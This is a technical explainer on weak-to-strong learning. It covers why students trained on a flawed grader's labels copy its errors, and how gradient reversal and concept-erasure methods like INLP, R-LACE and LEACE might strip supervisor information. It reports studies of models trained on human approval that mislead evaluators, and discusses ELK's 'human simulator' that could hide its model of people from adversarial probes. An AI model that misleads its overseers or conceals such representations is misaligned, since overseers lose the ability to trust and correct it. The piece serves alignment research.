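# Penalizing and erasing supervisor information in students trained on weak labels

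## What a student can learn from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Weak-to-strong learning trains a capable AI model on labels from a less capable supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person. Safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to train models on tasks that people are bad at judging. The labels contain information about both the correct answers and the supervisor's systematic mistakes, and a model trained to reproduce the labels can learn either. Two kinds of method might help it learn the correct answers. One penalizes the model during training whenever a second model can read facts about the supervisor from it. The other deletes those facts from the model's internal state.

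*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experimental setup that later work mostly follows. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a small language model, the weak supervisor, on true answers (fine-tuning is further training on one task) and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

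### A grader who accepts confident wrong proofs

Suppose the task is to decide whether a mathematical proof is valid, and the supervisor is a grader whose one flaw is that it accepts wrong proofs if they look polished enough. Real graders do this. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 888 proofs that experts had already checked. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 96.4% of the valid proofs but only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues chose plausible proofs that were hard to judge, so the everyday error rate is probably lower. The bias also varies between graders. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was right on 78.9% of the valid proofs and 73.3% of the invalid ones.

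Giving the grader the solution doesn't fix the habit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems, then gave models the reference solution and marking scheme and asked them to grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. Three of the four models over-graded by roughly 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, while the fourth was too harsh. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an example of such a proof, an elaborate argument about paths that never checks that the paths do not cross, although the proof depends on it. The grader in that work over-credited about as often as it under-credited, so a grader can have a recognizable weakness without being lenient on average.

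Human supervisors also make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators accepted 41.0% of a model's incorrect answers on a question-answering task. After the model had trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval, they accepted 65.1% of its incorrect answers.

Some notation makes the problem precise. For each proof:

- Y is the true answer, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid.
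- W is the supervisor's label, 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".
- E is the error indicator, 1 where W differs from Y and 0 elsewhere.
- H is the student's internal representation of the proof, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict.
- S is the student's output, here the probability it gives to "valid".

Suppose that of 1,000 proofs, 600 are valid, 200 are wrong and clumsy, and 200 are wrong and confident. The grader accepts the valid proofs and the confident wrong ones, so it is 80% accurate, and E is 1 on exactly the 200 confident wrong proofs. A truthful student's S tracks Y, while an imitating student's S tracks W, including on those 200 proofs.

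### Why imitation lowers the training loss

Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far S is from the labels W. The loss does not include Y.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a student's loss on each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the label. Suppose both students give 95% probability to the verdict they favor. Each then has a loss of 0.05 on proofs where its verdict matches the grader's and 3.00 on proofs where it does not. The imitating student always matches the grader, so its average loss is 0.05. The truthful student matches on 800 proofs and differs on the other 200, so its average loss is 0.64. The entire difference comes from the 200 proofs that the grader gets wrong and the truthful student gets right.

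The truthful student could reduce its loss by hedging. Half the wrong proofs are labeled "accept", so a student that can only tell right from wrong minimizes its loss on the wrong ones by answering 50%. Its average loss then falls to 0.31, which is still six times the imitator's, and it no longer calls wrong proofs wrong.

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. Real students often don't, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student has more capacity than its supervisor, its training includes stronger regularization (a pressure toward simple solutions), or training stops before the student has absorbed the errors. EleutherAI, a research group that reran the experiments on openly available models, offers a more intuitive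 account, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, but a student pretrained on a lot of text starts out closer to the true one. Good generalization then depends on the student not fitting its training objective too well, and Burns and colleagues did find cases in which accuracy on true answers fell as training went on.

Experiments with small models as supervisors may also understate the danger. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably already have representations of how people think and judge, because they train on human text. A language model has had much less chance to learn how a smaller one errs.

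### Which mistakes a student can pick up

Imitating a supervisor's mistakes helps a student only if the mistakes are predictable from the input. If the grader decided every fifth proof's grade by coin flip, no student could predict those grades on new proofs, and the best it could do would be to learn which proofs are correct.

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on a set of science questions. In one condition, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes. In the other, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were just as inaccurate, so the two conditions differed only in the structure of the errors. The student barely improved on the classifier but did substantially better than the labels with random errors.

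*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern in a small model that sorts messages such as support tickets. Corrupting 20% of the training labels at random lowered the model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while consistently swapping 20% of them for the answer most easily confused with the original lowered it by 7.4. These are single runs on synthetic data, and the researchers injected the errors themselves, so the comparison is about label noise in general, not weak supervisors.

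For one simple kind of student the rule is exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students under squared error and define the supervisor's error as a signed quantity, e, the label minus the truth. In their main case, a student that finds the best fit to the labels within what it can represent, its expected squared error is

$$A + \lVert P e\rVert^2,$$

where A is the error it would make even with true labels, and Pe is the part of the supervisor's error that the student is able to represent. It inherits that part in full and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the student ends up at 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theory does not cover the fine-tuning of a whole neural network. Still, it makes clear why the accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to what the student will learn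 from them.

### Measuring how far the student gets

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the performance of the same strong model trained on true answers. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%. The student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.58. A stronger student was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its PGR was only 0.42 because its ceiling was 74.9%.

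A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0, but so does a student that makes as many mistakes as its supervisor, but different ones. A score of 0 is therefore not enough to show imitation. Detecting it requires counting how often the student repeats the supervisor's answer on the examples the supervisor got wrong (E = 1).

PGR has risen greatly since 2023, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two of the researchers had reached by tuning earlier methods by hand. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no statistically significant improvement, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*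 (2026). Any penalty or erasure now has to outperform these strong methods. None of the five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail penalizes or erases information about the supervisor, though one explicitly models when the weak labels are wrong.

### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the representation H. When the input is a proof, several thousand numbers describe it together, and usually no single number corresponds to "valid" or "confidently written".

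A linear direction assigns a positive or negative weight to each of the network's activations, and the weighted activations sum to a single score. If that score is high for valid proofs and low for invalid ones, the network represents validity along that direction. Another direction might track how confident the prose sounds, and a third might track whether this particular grader would accept the proof.

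A probe is a small predictor that someone trains on H to find such a recipe. The usual choice is logistic regression, which finds one direction and a cutoff. Burns and colleagues trained probes on true answers for a group of language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model and 78% after it was fine-tuned on *weak* labels, which was noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers. So H can hold the truth in a form that a probe can read while S repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove the mistakes and keep the rest, although a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the student may not use it.

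### The proposal and where it can act

If a student has to represent some information about its supervisor in order to imitate them, removing that information might leave the student with only the truth to learn. This idea has two forms.

The first is a penalty. While the student trains on W, an adversary (a second model) trains to predict a fact about the supervisor from H or S: which supervisor wrote the label, what the label was, or whether it was wrong. The student's objective becomes

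$$\text{loss on the weak labels} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{adversary's loss},$$

so that it does better when the adversary does worse. The number λ sets how much this matters relative to fitting the labels.

The second, erasure, finds the directions in H that reveal the fact and transforms H so that a given class of predictors, usually linear ones, can no longer recover it.

Penalizing and erasing information have both long been used to correct known biases. Burns and colleagues cite adversarial training as a common method, but add that weak supervision is a particularly hard version of the problem because nobody knows the bias in advance.

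The method's effect depends on where it is applied. At an internal layer, it can stop later layers from using the removed information, provided they cannot rebuild it from what remains. At the output, it acts on the behavior people care about, but it can also penalize correct answers. For example, the proof grader accepted every proof that a perfectly truthful student calls "valid", and accepted half the time when the student says "invalid". Because the grader's behavior depends on the truth, even this student's output carries information about both W and E. A penalty on all such information would therefore penalize the student for answering correctly.

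The remaining place to act is the residual, S minus Y. If S is a plain verdict of 0 or 1, the truthful student's residual is 0 on every proof and gives an adversary no information. The imitating student's residual is 1 on the 200 confident wrong proofs and 0 elsewhere, which is exactly E. Acting on the residual therefore penalizes the copied mistakes and leaves the correct answers alone. But computing it requires knowing Y, which takes trusted labels, examples whose true answers someone has established by other means. Weak supervisors are used because trusted labels are scarce.

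### What kind of evidence exists

The evidence is mostly indirect. No published experiment appears to have trained a student on a weak model's labels, penalized or erased the student's information about that supervisor, and measured whether the student became more truthful. The closest is probably *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), which trained students on labels from biased supervisors, but its remedy was to retrain the student on the examples it was most confident about.

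What does exist comes from neighboring settings:

- a worst-case argument that a student could contain a full model of its supervisor (a "human simulator") and hide it from any adversary
- mathematics on what linear erasure guarantees, and on what hiding the supervisor's errors costs in fit to the labels
- experiments with adversarial penalties, mostly on models that learn from ordinary labels and have to hide something else, such as a person's gender
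- experiments that erase information from frozen representations, where the network has no chance to adapt
- experiments in which training continues after the removal, and the network can represent the information again in another form
- weak-supervision experiments, which have the right kind of student but use other remedies
- audits that search a trained model for information it does not show in its answers

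## How gradient reversal and linear erasure work

Researchers developed both methods for other problems. Gradient reversal comes from domain adaptation, in which a model trains on one kind of data, such as computer-generated traffic signs, and is then used on another, such as photographs of real ones. Linear erasure comes mostly from work on removing gender information from language models' representations. Below, Z stands for the information to be hidden, which for a student with a weak supervisor could be the supervisor's label W or the error indicator E.

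### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the method, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, gave it a fuller treatment. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into H, a label predictor turns H into the output S, and an adversary predicts Z from the same H. With θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the adjustable parameters of the three parts, the objective is

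$$J(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

For a student trained on the proof grader's weak labels, the task loss is the loss on those labels. The adversary's loss might measure how badly the adversary predicts E on the proofs with trusted labels.

The feature extractor and label predictor minimize J, while the adversary maximizes it. The adversary's loss has a minus sign in front, so maximizing J just means predicting Z better. Training aims for a saddle point, a set of parameters at which neither side can improve its own result by changing alone:

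$$(\hat\theta_f, \hat\theta_y) = \arg\min_{\theta_f, \theta_y} J(\theta_f, \theta_y, \hat\theta_d), \qquad \hat\theta_d = \arg\max_{\theta_d} J(\hat\theta_f, \hat\theta_y, \theta_d).$$

In each training step, with learning rate μ, the parameters change as follows:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \quad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_y}, \quad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

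This is ordinary gradient descent except for the minus sign before λ. With a plus sign, the update would train the feature extractor to lower the adversary's loss, making Z easier to predict from H.

Ganin and Lempitsky found a simple way to implement the minus sign in standard training software, which makes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes H, the predictions, and the losses. The backward pass starts from the losses and computes how a small change in each parameter would affect them. Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer, which has no parameters of its own, between the feature extractor and the adversary. The layer leaves H unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No mathematical function behaves this way, and Ganin and colleagues call it a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions, but the software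 needs only a rule for each pass.

For a confident wrong proof, E = 1. If the adversary is a logistic regression with weights u that gives probability q to an error, the gradient of its loss with respect to H is (q − 1)u. Ordinary descent would move H in the direction of u and raise q. Gradient reversal moves H the opposite way and lowers q. On a proof that the grader judged correctly, reversal moves H in the direction of u. The two groups of proofs therefore move closer together along u, and the adversary's next updates fit whatever differences remain.

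Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the adversary can compute everything the label predictor can. If it can't, H could hold information about the supervisor in a form that the label predictor uses but the adversary can't detect.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to weak supervision. It bounds a model's error on the new domain by the sum of its error on the old domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and a term that is small only if some single classifier does well on both. This bound is useful when the old domain's labels are correct, but a low error on a weak supervisor's labels may only mean that the model imitates the supervisor well.

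Hao, Yu and Hu (2021), in *Knowing False Negatives*, used gradient reversal to train models that extract relations between people and places from sentences. The labels come from an incomplete database, so many sentences that express a relation are labeled "none". Hao and colleagues first train a filter and set aside the "none" sentences that it scores as likely to express a relation. The filter relies on neural networks tending to learn clean patterns before they memorize noise. Gradient reversal then makes these suspect sentences hard to distinguish from sentences with a relation label, and a classifier trained on the labeled relations assigns the suspect sentences new labels. The adversary's target is in effect a guess at E, made without any trusted labels. But these errors come from gaps in a database, and a similar filter might not detect a weak supervisor's errors as well.

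### Setting λ and keeping training stable

Early in training the adversary has learned little, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually from 0 toward 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\gamma p}} - 1,$$

where p is the fraction of training completed and γ is 10. This gives a λ of 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The adversary trains at full strength from the start, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor.

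*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) notes that gradient reversal is vulnerable to vanishing gradients. If the adversary assigns 99% probability to the correct value of Z, the gradient at its output is only 0.01, so the feature extractor gets almost no signal when H reveals the most about Z. Ganin and Lempitsky describe a variant that avoids this by training the feature extractor to minimize the adversary's loss on swapped labels, which raises the gradient in this example to 0.99.

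Gradients can also be too large. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, describes how a single outlier can destabilize training. The usual remedy is to cap the gradient.

The student can also raise the adversary's loss by making it confidently wrong. H then still contains Z with the sign flipped, and the adversary adapts after a few updates. This cycle can repeat without the two settling. Even if they settle with the adversary at chance, a newly trained classifier may still recover Z.

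### Giving the adversary the true answer

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) attaches the adversary to the output S and varies what else it receives. If the adversary receives only S, the penalty discourages any statistical relationship between S and Z, a goal fairness researchers call demographic parity. If it also receives the true answer Y, the penalty discourages only the information about Z that S adds to Y, a goal they call equality of odds.

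For the proof grader, the choice decides which student the penalty favors. Let S be a plain verdict and Z be E, and let the adversary predict as well as its inputs allow. Its average cross-entropy loss is then:

| Adversary's inputs | Loss if it ignores S | Loss with the truthful student | Loss with the imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| S and Y | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

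The penalty rewards a student for a high adversary loss, so an adversary that receives only S favors the imitating student. When the truthful student calls a proof invalid, there is a 50% chance that the grader was wrong, compared with 25% when the imitating student accepts a proof. Penalizing information about E this way would push the student toward the imitation that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

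Adding Y to the adversary's input reverses the result. The adversary can reach a loss of 0.28 from Y alone, and the truthful student's verdict doesn't lower that loss. The imitating student's verdict is W, and W and Y together determine E.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If even the best adversary cannot get its loss below the conditional entropy of Z given Y (the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known), then S and Z are independent given Y. They also show that training reaches this condition if it converges, but their proof assumes convexity, which they acknowledge neural networks lack.

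Their update rule differs a little from gradient reversal. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the student's parameters. The student then takes a step against

$$g - \operatorname{proj}_a g - \alpha a.$$

The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along a, so that learning the task doesn't help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α plays the same role as λ.

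This version can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues report that without adjustments, training got stuck in solutions that were often closer to the unconditional goal than to the conditional one. That would be a serious failure for the proof grader, since the unconditional penalty on E favors imitation. To avoid this, they increase α with the square root of the number of steps and shrink the step size in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They warn that poor settings make training diverge quickly.

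The harder problem is getting the true label Y. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the student trains on Y, so the adversary can use it too. With a weak supervisor, the adversary can train only on examples with trusted labels. However, Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier technique that trains the adversary on examples from a single class. Since this grader errs only on wrong proofs, a trusted collection of wrong proofs may be enough.

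### Iterative nullspace projection

Erasure avoids the contest between two networks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which leaves the network alone and edits its representations. The null space of a linear probe is the set of vectors to which the probe's weights give a score of zero. Projecting H onto it deletes the direction that the probe reads. The method repeats this in a loop:

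1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict Z from H.
2. Replace every H with H − (wᵀH / wᵀw)w, which has no component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value of Z.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict Z. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection. For a binary Z, n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

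The loop can also erase information about the truth, Y. Suppose H consists of just two numbers, Y and W, and the aim is to erase W. The first probe reads W, and the projection deletes it. But Y still predicts W, because the grader accepts every valid proof and only half of the wrong ones.

Whether INLP now stops depends on how it measures chance. A classifier that uses Y can get at most 80% of the grader's labels right, which is no better than always guessing "accept", so INLP would stop under a rule based on accuracy. Under a rule based on cross-entropy, it would continue, because Y lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.28. The next round would delete Y and leave nothing. The loss-based definition of linear guardedness also requires removing this information.

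Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a variant that works better here. In each round, they train the classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task. For the grader, the classifier would learn to predict W only among valid proofs or only among wrong ones. Once the second number is gone, nothing left in H predicts W within either group, and the loop stops with Y intact under either rule. Fitting this conditional erasure requires trusted labels, but the projection can then be applied to any input without them.

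After erasing Z, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and retrain its final layer on the task labels. This works in their setting because the task labels and Z are different things, such as a person's profession and gender. With a weak supervisor, the task labels and Z can both be W, in which case the final layer has to predict exactly what the erasure removed. Avoiding this would require either retraining the layer on trusted labels or erasing something other than W.

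### R-LACE: erasure as a minimax game

INLP deletes the direction that is best for predicting Z. This may not be the direction whose removal does the most damage to prediction, so INLP can delete more than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the more damaging direction directly. They set up a minimax game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P:

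$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \sum_{n} \ell\left(z_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P h_n)\right).$$

Here h_n and z_n are the representation and the value of Z for example n, and ℓ is the predictor's loss. The function g⁻¹ converts the predictor's score into a prediction, such as a probability. The set 𝒫_k contains the orthogonal projections that remove k directions, so if H has D dimensions, D − k remain. The user chooses k in advance, ideally the smallest number that maximizes the loss.

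For linear regression with a single-number Z, the game's exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between H and Z. INLP would remove the direction of the regression weights, which is different when the components of H are correlated with one another.

They differ in the two-number example. The covariance of (Y, W) with W is (0.12, 0.16), so R-LACE removes the direction (3, 4). This leaves a single number, 4Y − 3W up to scale, which equals 1 for valid proofs, 0 for clumsy wrong ones and −3 for confident wrong ones. Its average is 0 both among the proofs the grader accepts and among those it rejects, so it can't help a linear predictor of W. Yet a cutoff between 0 and 1 still separates every valid proof from every wrong one.

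Logistic regression has no such formula. Optimizing over projections is difficult because the set of projections is not convex, as a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore search the set's convex hull, known as the Fantope, which consists of the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. They named the method Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE) after this relaxation. The algorithm alternates between a step on θ that lowers the predictor's loss and a step on P that raises it. After each step on P, it replaces P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope. This resembles adversarial training with a linear adversary, except that P is trained against the adversary while the network stays fixed.

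### LEACE: erasure in one formula

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does away with the alternating steps. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere, proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between H and Z. Many edits would achieve it. Among those that multiply H by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE is the one that changes H the least in mean squared distance:

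$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Here x is the representation of one input, μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix of H. The formula works from right to left:

- x − μ centers the representation.
- Σ^(−1/2) whitens it, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with Z. It keeps that part and discards the rest.
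- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening.
- Subtracting the result from x removes the part that a linear predictor could use.

If H does not vary at all in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary Z because it only has to make two averages equal. The covariance between H and Z is then a single vector, σ, which points along the difference between the two averages, and P projects onto a single line. If the averages are already equal, LEACE changes nothing. With c classes, it removes at most c − 1 directions.

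In the binary case, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\beta^\top (x - \mu)}{\beta^\top \sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma.$$

When the probe is a linear regression, INLP deletes the direction β and R-LACE deletes the direction σ. LEACE uses both directions, measuring x along β and correcting it along σ. This makes it an *oblique* projection, meaning that it doesn't move points at right angles to the space they land in. Guardedness determines which direction must be removed but not where the points end up, so LEACE chooses where they land to keep the edit small.

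In the two-number example, β uses only W. LEACE turns (Y, W) into (Y − 0.75(W − 0.8), 0.8), a mean squared change of 0.25. The orthogonal projection that removes the direction (3, 4) keeps the same information but changes H more, with a mean squared change of 0.30.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the side effects of an erasure with an interference score, which is the share of one concept's readability that disappears when LEACE erases another. If we measure readability by explained variance, erasing W in the example removes 37.5% of the linear readability of Y. The score can overstate the loss, since a simple cutoff still recovers Y perfectly. Pont and Garth use a differentiable version of LEACE so that they can optimize a transformation of H with the eraser inside the objective. LEACE can therefore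 be used during training, although people normally apply it afterward.

Erasing Z at one layer may not be enough if later layers can compute it again from what remains. The LEACE researchers propose concept scrubbing, which erases Z at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited representations to the second, and repeat through the last layer. They work in this order because each edit changes what the later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited network may fail. Oblique projections can also make vectors longer, and the growth can become too large over many layers. When an edit would increase the total variance, the researchers mix it with an orthogonal projection until the variance no longer increases. The mixture still erases Z because both projections do.

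### Oracle LEACE

LEACE has to infer from x how much to subtract. If the value z is available for each input, a more precise edit is possible, which the researchers call oracle LEACE:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{HZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z - \mathbb{E}[Z]),$$

where Σ_HZ is the covariance between H and Z, and Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of Z. This is the residual from a regression of H on Z, plus a constant that keeps the average of H unchanged. No other edit that brings the covariance to zero changes H less.

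The grader accepts 80% of proofs. Let d be the average representation of the accepted proofs minus that of the rejected ones. With W as Z, oracle LEACE shifts each accepted proof by −0.2d and each rejected one by 0.8d, so both groups have the same average representation.

The drawback of this method is that it needs Z for every input, including new inputs after training. That may be feasible for W if the supervisor can be run on all of them. It makes no sense for E, because anyone who knows both W and E also knows Y and doesn't need a student.

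### Nonlinear erasers

After the linear edits above, a nonlinear rule can still recover W from 4Y − 3W by outputting "reject" when the value is 0 and "accept" otherwise. Several methods are designed to prevent this.

Some papers extend the linear methods. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE game to nonlinear features of H, which it computes implicitly with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps INLP's loop but uses a neural network as the probe. It moves each representation along the gradient of the probe's score, toward the probe's decision boundary. With a linear probe and the right step size, this step is the same as the INLP projection.

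*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) argues that linear erasure on kernel features protects only against predictors that are linear in those features, so an adversary can recover Z by applying another nonlinear function. The paper's method, Obliviator, aims for full statistical independence from Z. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of one variable covary with smooth functions of another. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

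Obliviator repeats two steps. It first trains an encoder to produce a new representation whose HSIC is low with Z and high with the original representation, the current one and, where available, the task labels. It then finds functions of the new representation that covary strongly with what should be kept and not at all with Z. These functions become the input to the next encoder. Akbari and colleagues proceed gradually because a single optimization with conflicting aims would probably reach a poor solution. Working gradually also lets them track how much useful information each stage of erasure removes.

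Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, propose a simpler design. An encoder e turns x into a code, and a decoder d reconstructs x from the code together with z. The loss is

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x), Z),$$

with the first term averaged over the training examples. Since the decoder receives z separately, the code doesn't have to contain it. Everything else that the decoder needs has to come through the code. After training, the code serves as the erased representation, and computing it for a new input takes no labels.

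Simai and colleagues prove that with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, the code keeps everything in x except Z. They don't prove that training achieves these conditions. The proof assumes that x consists of Z and a remainder that is independent of Z. They point out that if the remainder gives information about Z, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible.

The proof grader violates this assumption. It accepts every valid proof, so a code that identifies valid proofs also reveals something about W. Making the code fully independent of W would therefore destroy some information about the truth. In the example, the linear methods could keep all the information about the truth only because nonlinear methods could still recover W.

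The methods compare as follows. "To fit" means that a method needs the labels only for the examples used to construct it.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | During training | Z for the adversary's training examples | Nothing in practice; in theory, H reveals nothing about Z if even the best possible adversary is at chance |
| Adversary that also receives Y | During training | Z and Y for the adversary's training examples | S adds nothing about Z beyond Y, if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from S |
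| INLP | Usually after training | Z to fit; also Y for the version within classes | Linear classifiers are no more accurate than a constant guess, once the loop has finished |
| R-LACE | Usually after training | Z to fit, and a choice of k | An exact optimum for linear regression; an approximate solution for classification |
| LEACE | Usually after training, but can be part of it | Z to fit | Linear guardedness on the data used to fit it, with the smallest edit of its kind |
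| Oracle LEACE | Whenever Z is available | Z for every input | Zero covariance with Z, with the smallest possible edit |
| Obliviator | After training | Z to fit; task labels are optional | Independence from Z if HSIC reaches zero, which training may not achieve |
| Encoder-decoder of Simai and colleagues | After training | Z to fit | Removes Z and keeps everything else, if reconstruction and independence are perfect and the rest of x is independent of Z |

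## The worst-case argument about a student that hides its model of the supervisor

Alignment researchers were discussing how to keep information about people out of a model before anyone ran a weak-to-strong experiment. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post, considers a model that learns to predict what people would say because this is easier than answering questions honestly. One way to prevent this is to withhold facts about people and the training process, so that the model can't predict people well. The post argues mostly against the idea, because a model can learn how people think from anything they have made, and the answers it trains on also teach it how they see the world. Keeping a fixed set of facts secret also becomes less reliable as models get more sophisticated.

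A comment under the post describes something closer to an adversarial penalty. An adversary tries to extract facts about people from the model's intermediate states, and training rewards the model when the adversary fails. The commenter worried that the model might learn the facts anyway and easily obscure them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, later developed a similar general argument.

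### The direct translator and the human simulator

ARC's argument concerns a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI includes a predictor that forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

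Christiano and colleagues want to get this knowledge out by adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor knows into human terms.
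- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the tampering fools people, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The reporter corresponds to the student in weak-to-strong learning. The human simulator is a student that imitates its supervisor, and the direct translator is a student that answers truthfully as long as the predictor knows the answer. But Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training labels contain no mistakes, in which case both reporters have the same training loss and a slight preference for one would be enough to select it. They point out that if people make mistakes, training favors the simulator, which copies those mistakes. A weak supervisor makes many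 mistakes, so a penalty on its student has to outweigh the lower training loss that the student gets from imitation.

Since good behavior in training can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues conclude that training probably has to use something else, such as the structure of the reporter's computation. They evaluate each idea through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would produce the wrong reporter. One such situation, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal. They chose this standard because a method that works on models of roughly human ability might fail soon afterward, with little warning. Under this standard, a proposal can lose the game and still work most of the time.

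### Mind-blindness

In early 2022, ARC held a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Calvin McCarter's entry, which won an honorable mention, aimed to give the reporter "mind-blindness". It adds two models to the reporter:

1. A separate human simulator receives the predictor's state and a question about what a person believes, and trains to predict the person's answer.
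2. A detector trains to predict the activations of that simulator from the activations of the reporter.
3. The reporter trains to answer questions correctly and, at the same time, to make the detector inaccurate.

The third step sets up the same contest as gradient reversal, except that Z is now the whole internal state of another model. McCarter chose this target because a reporter could appear unable to predict people's answers while containing everything needed to predict them. Looking for the intermediate steps of a simulation might detect the simulation even if the final prediction never appears.

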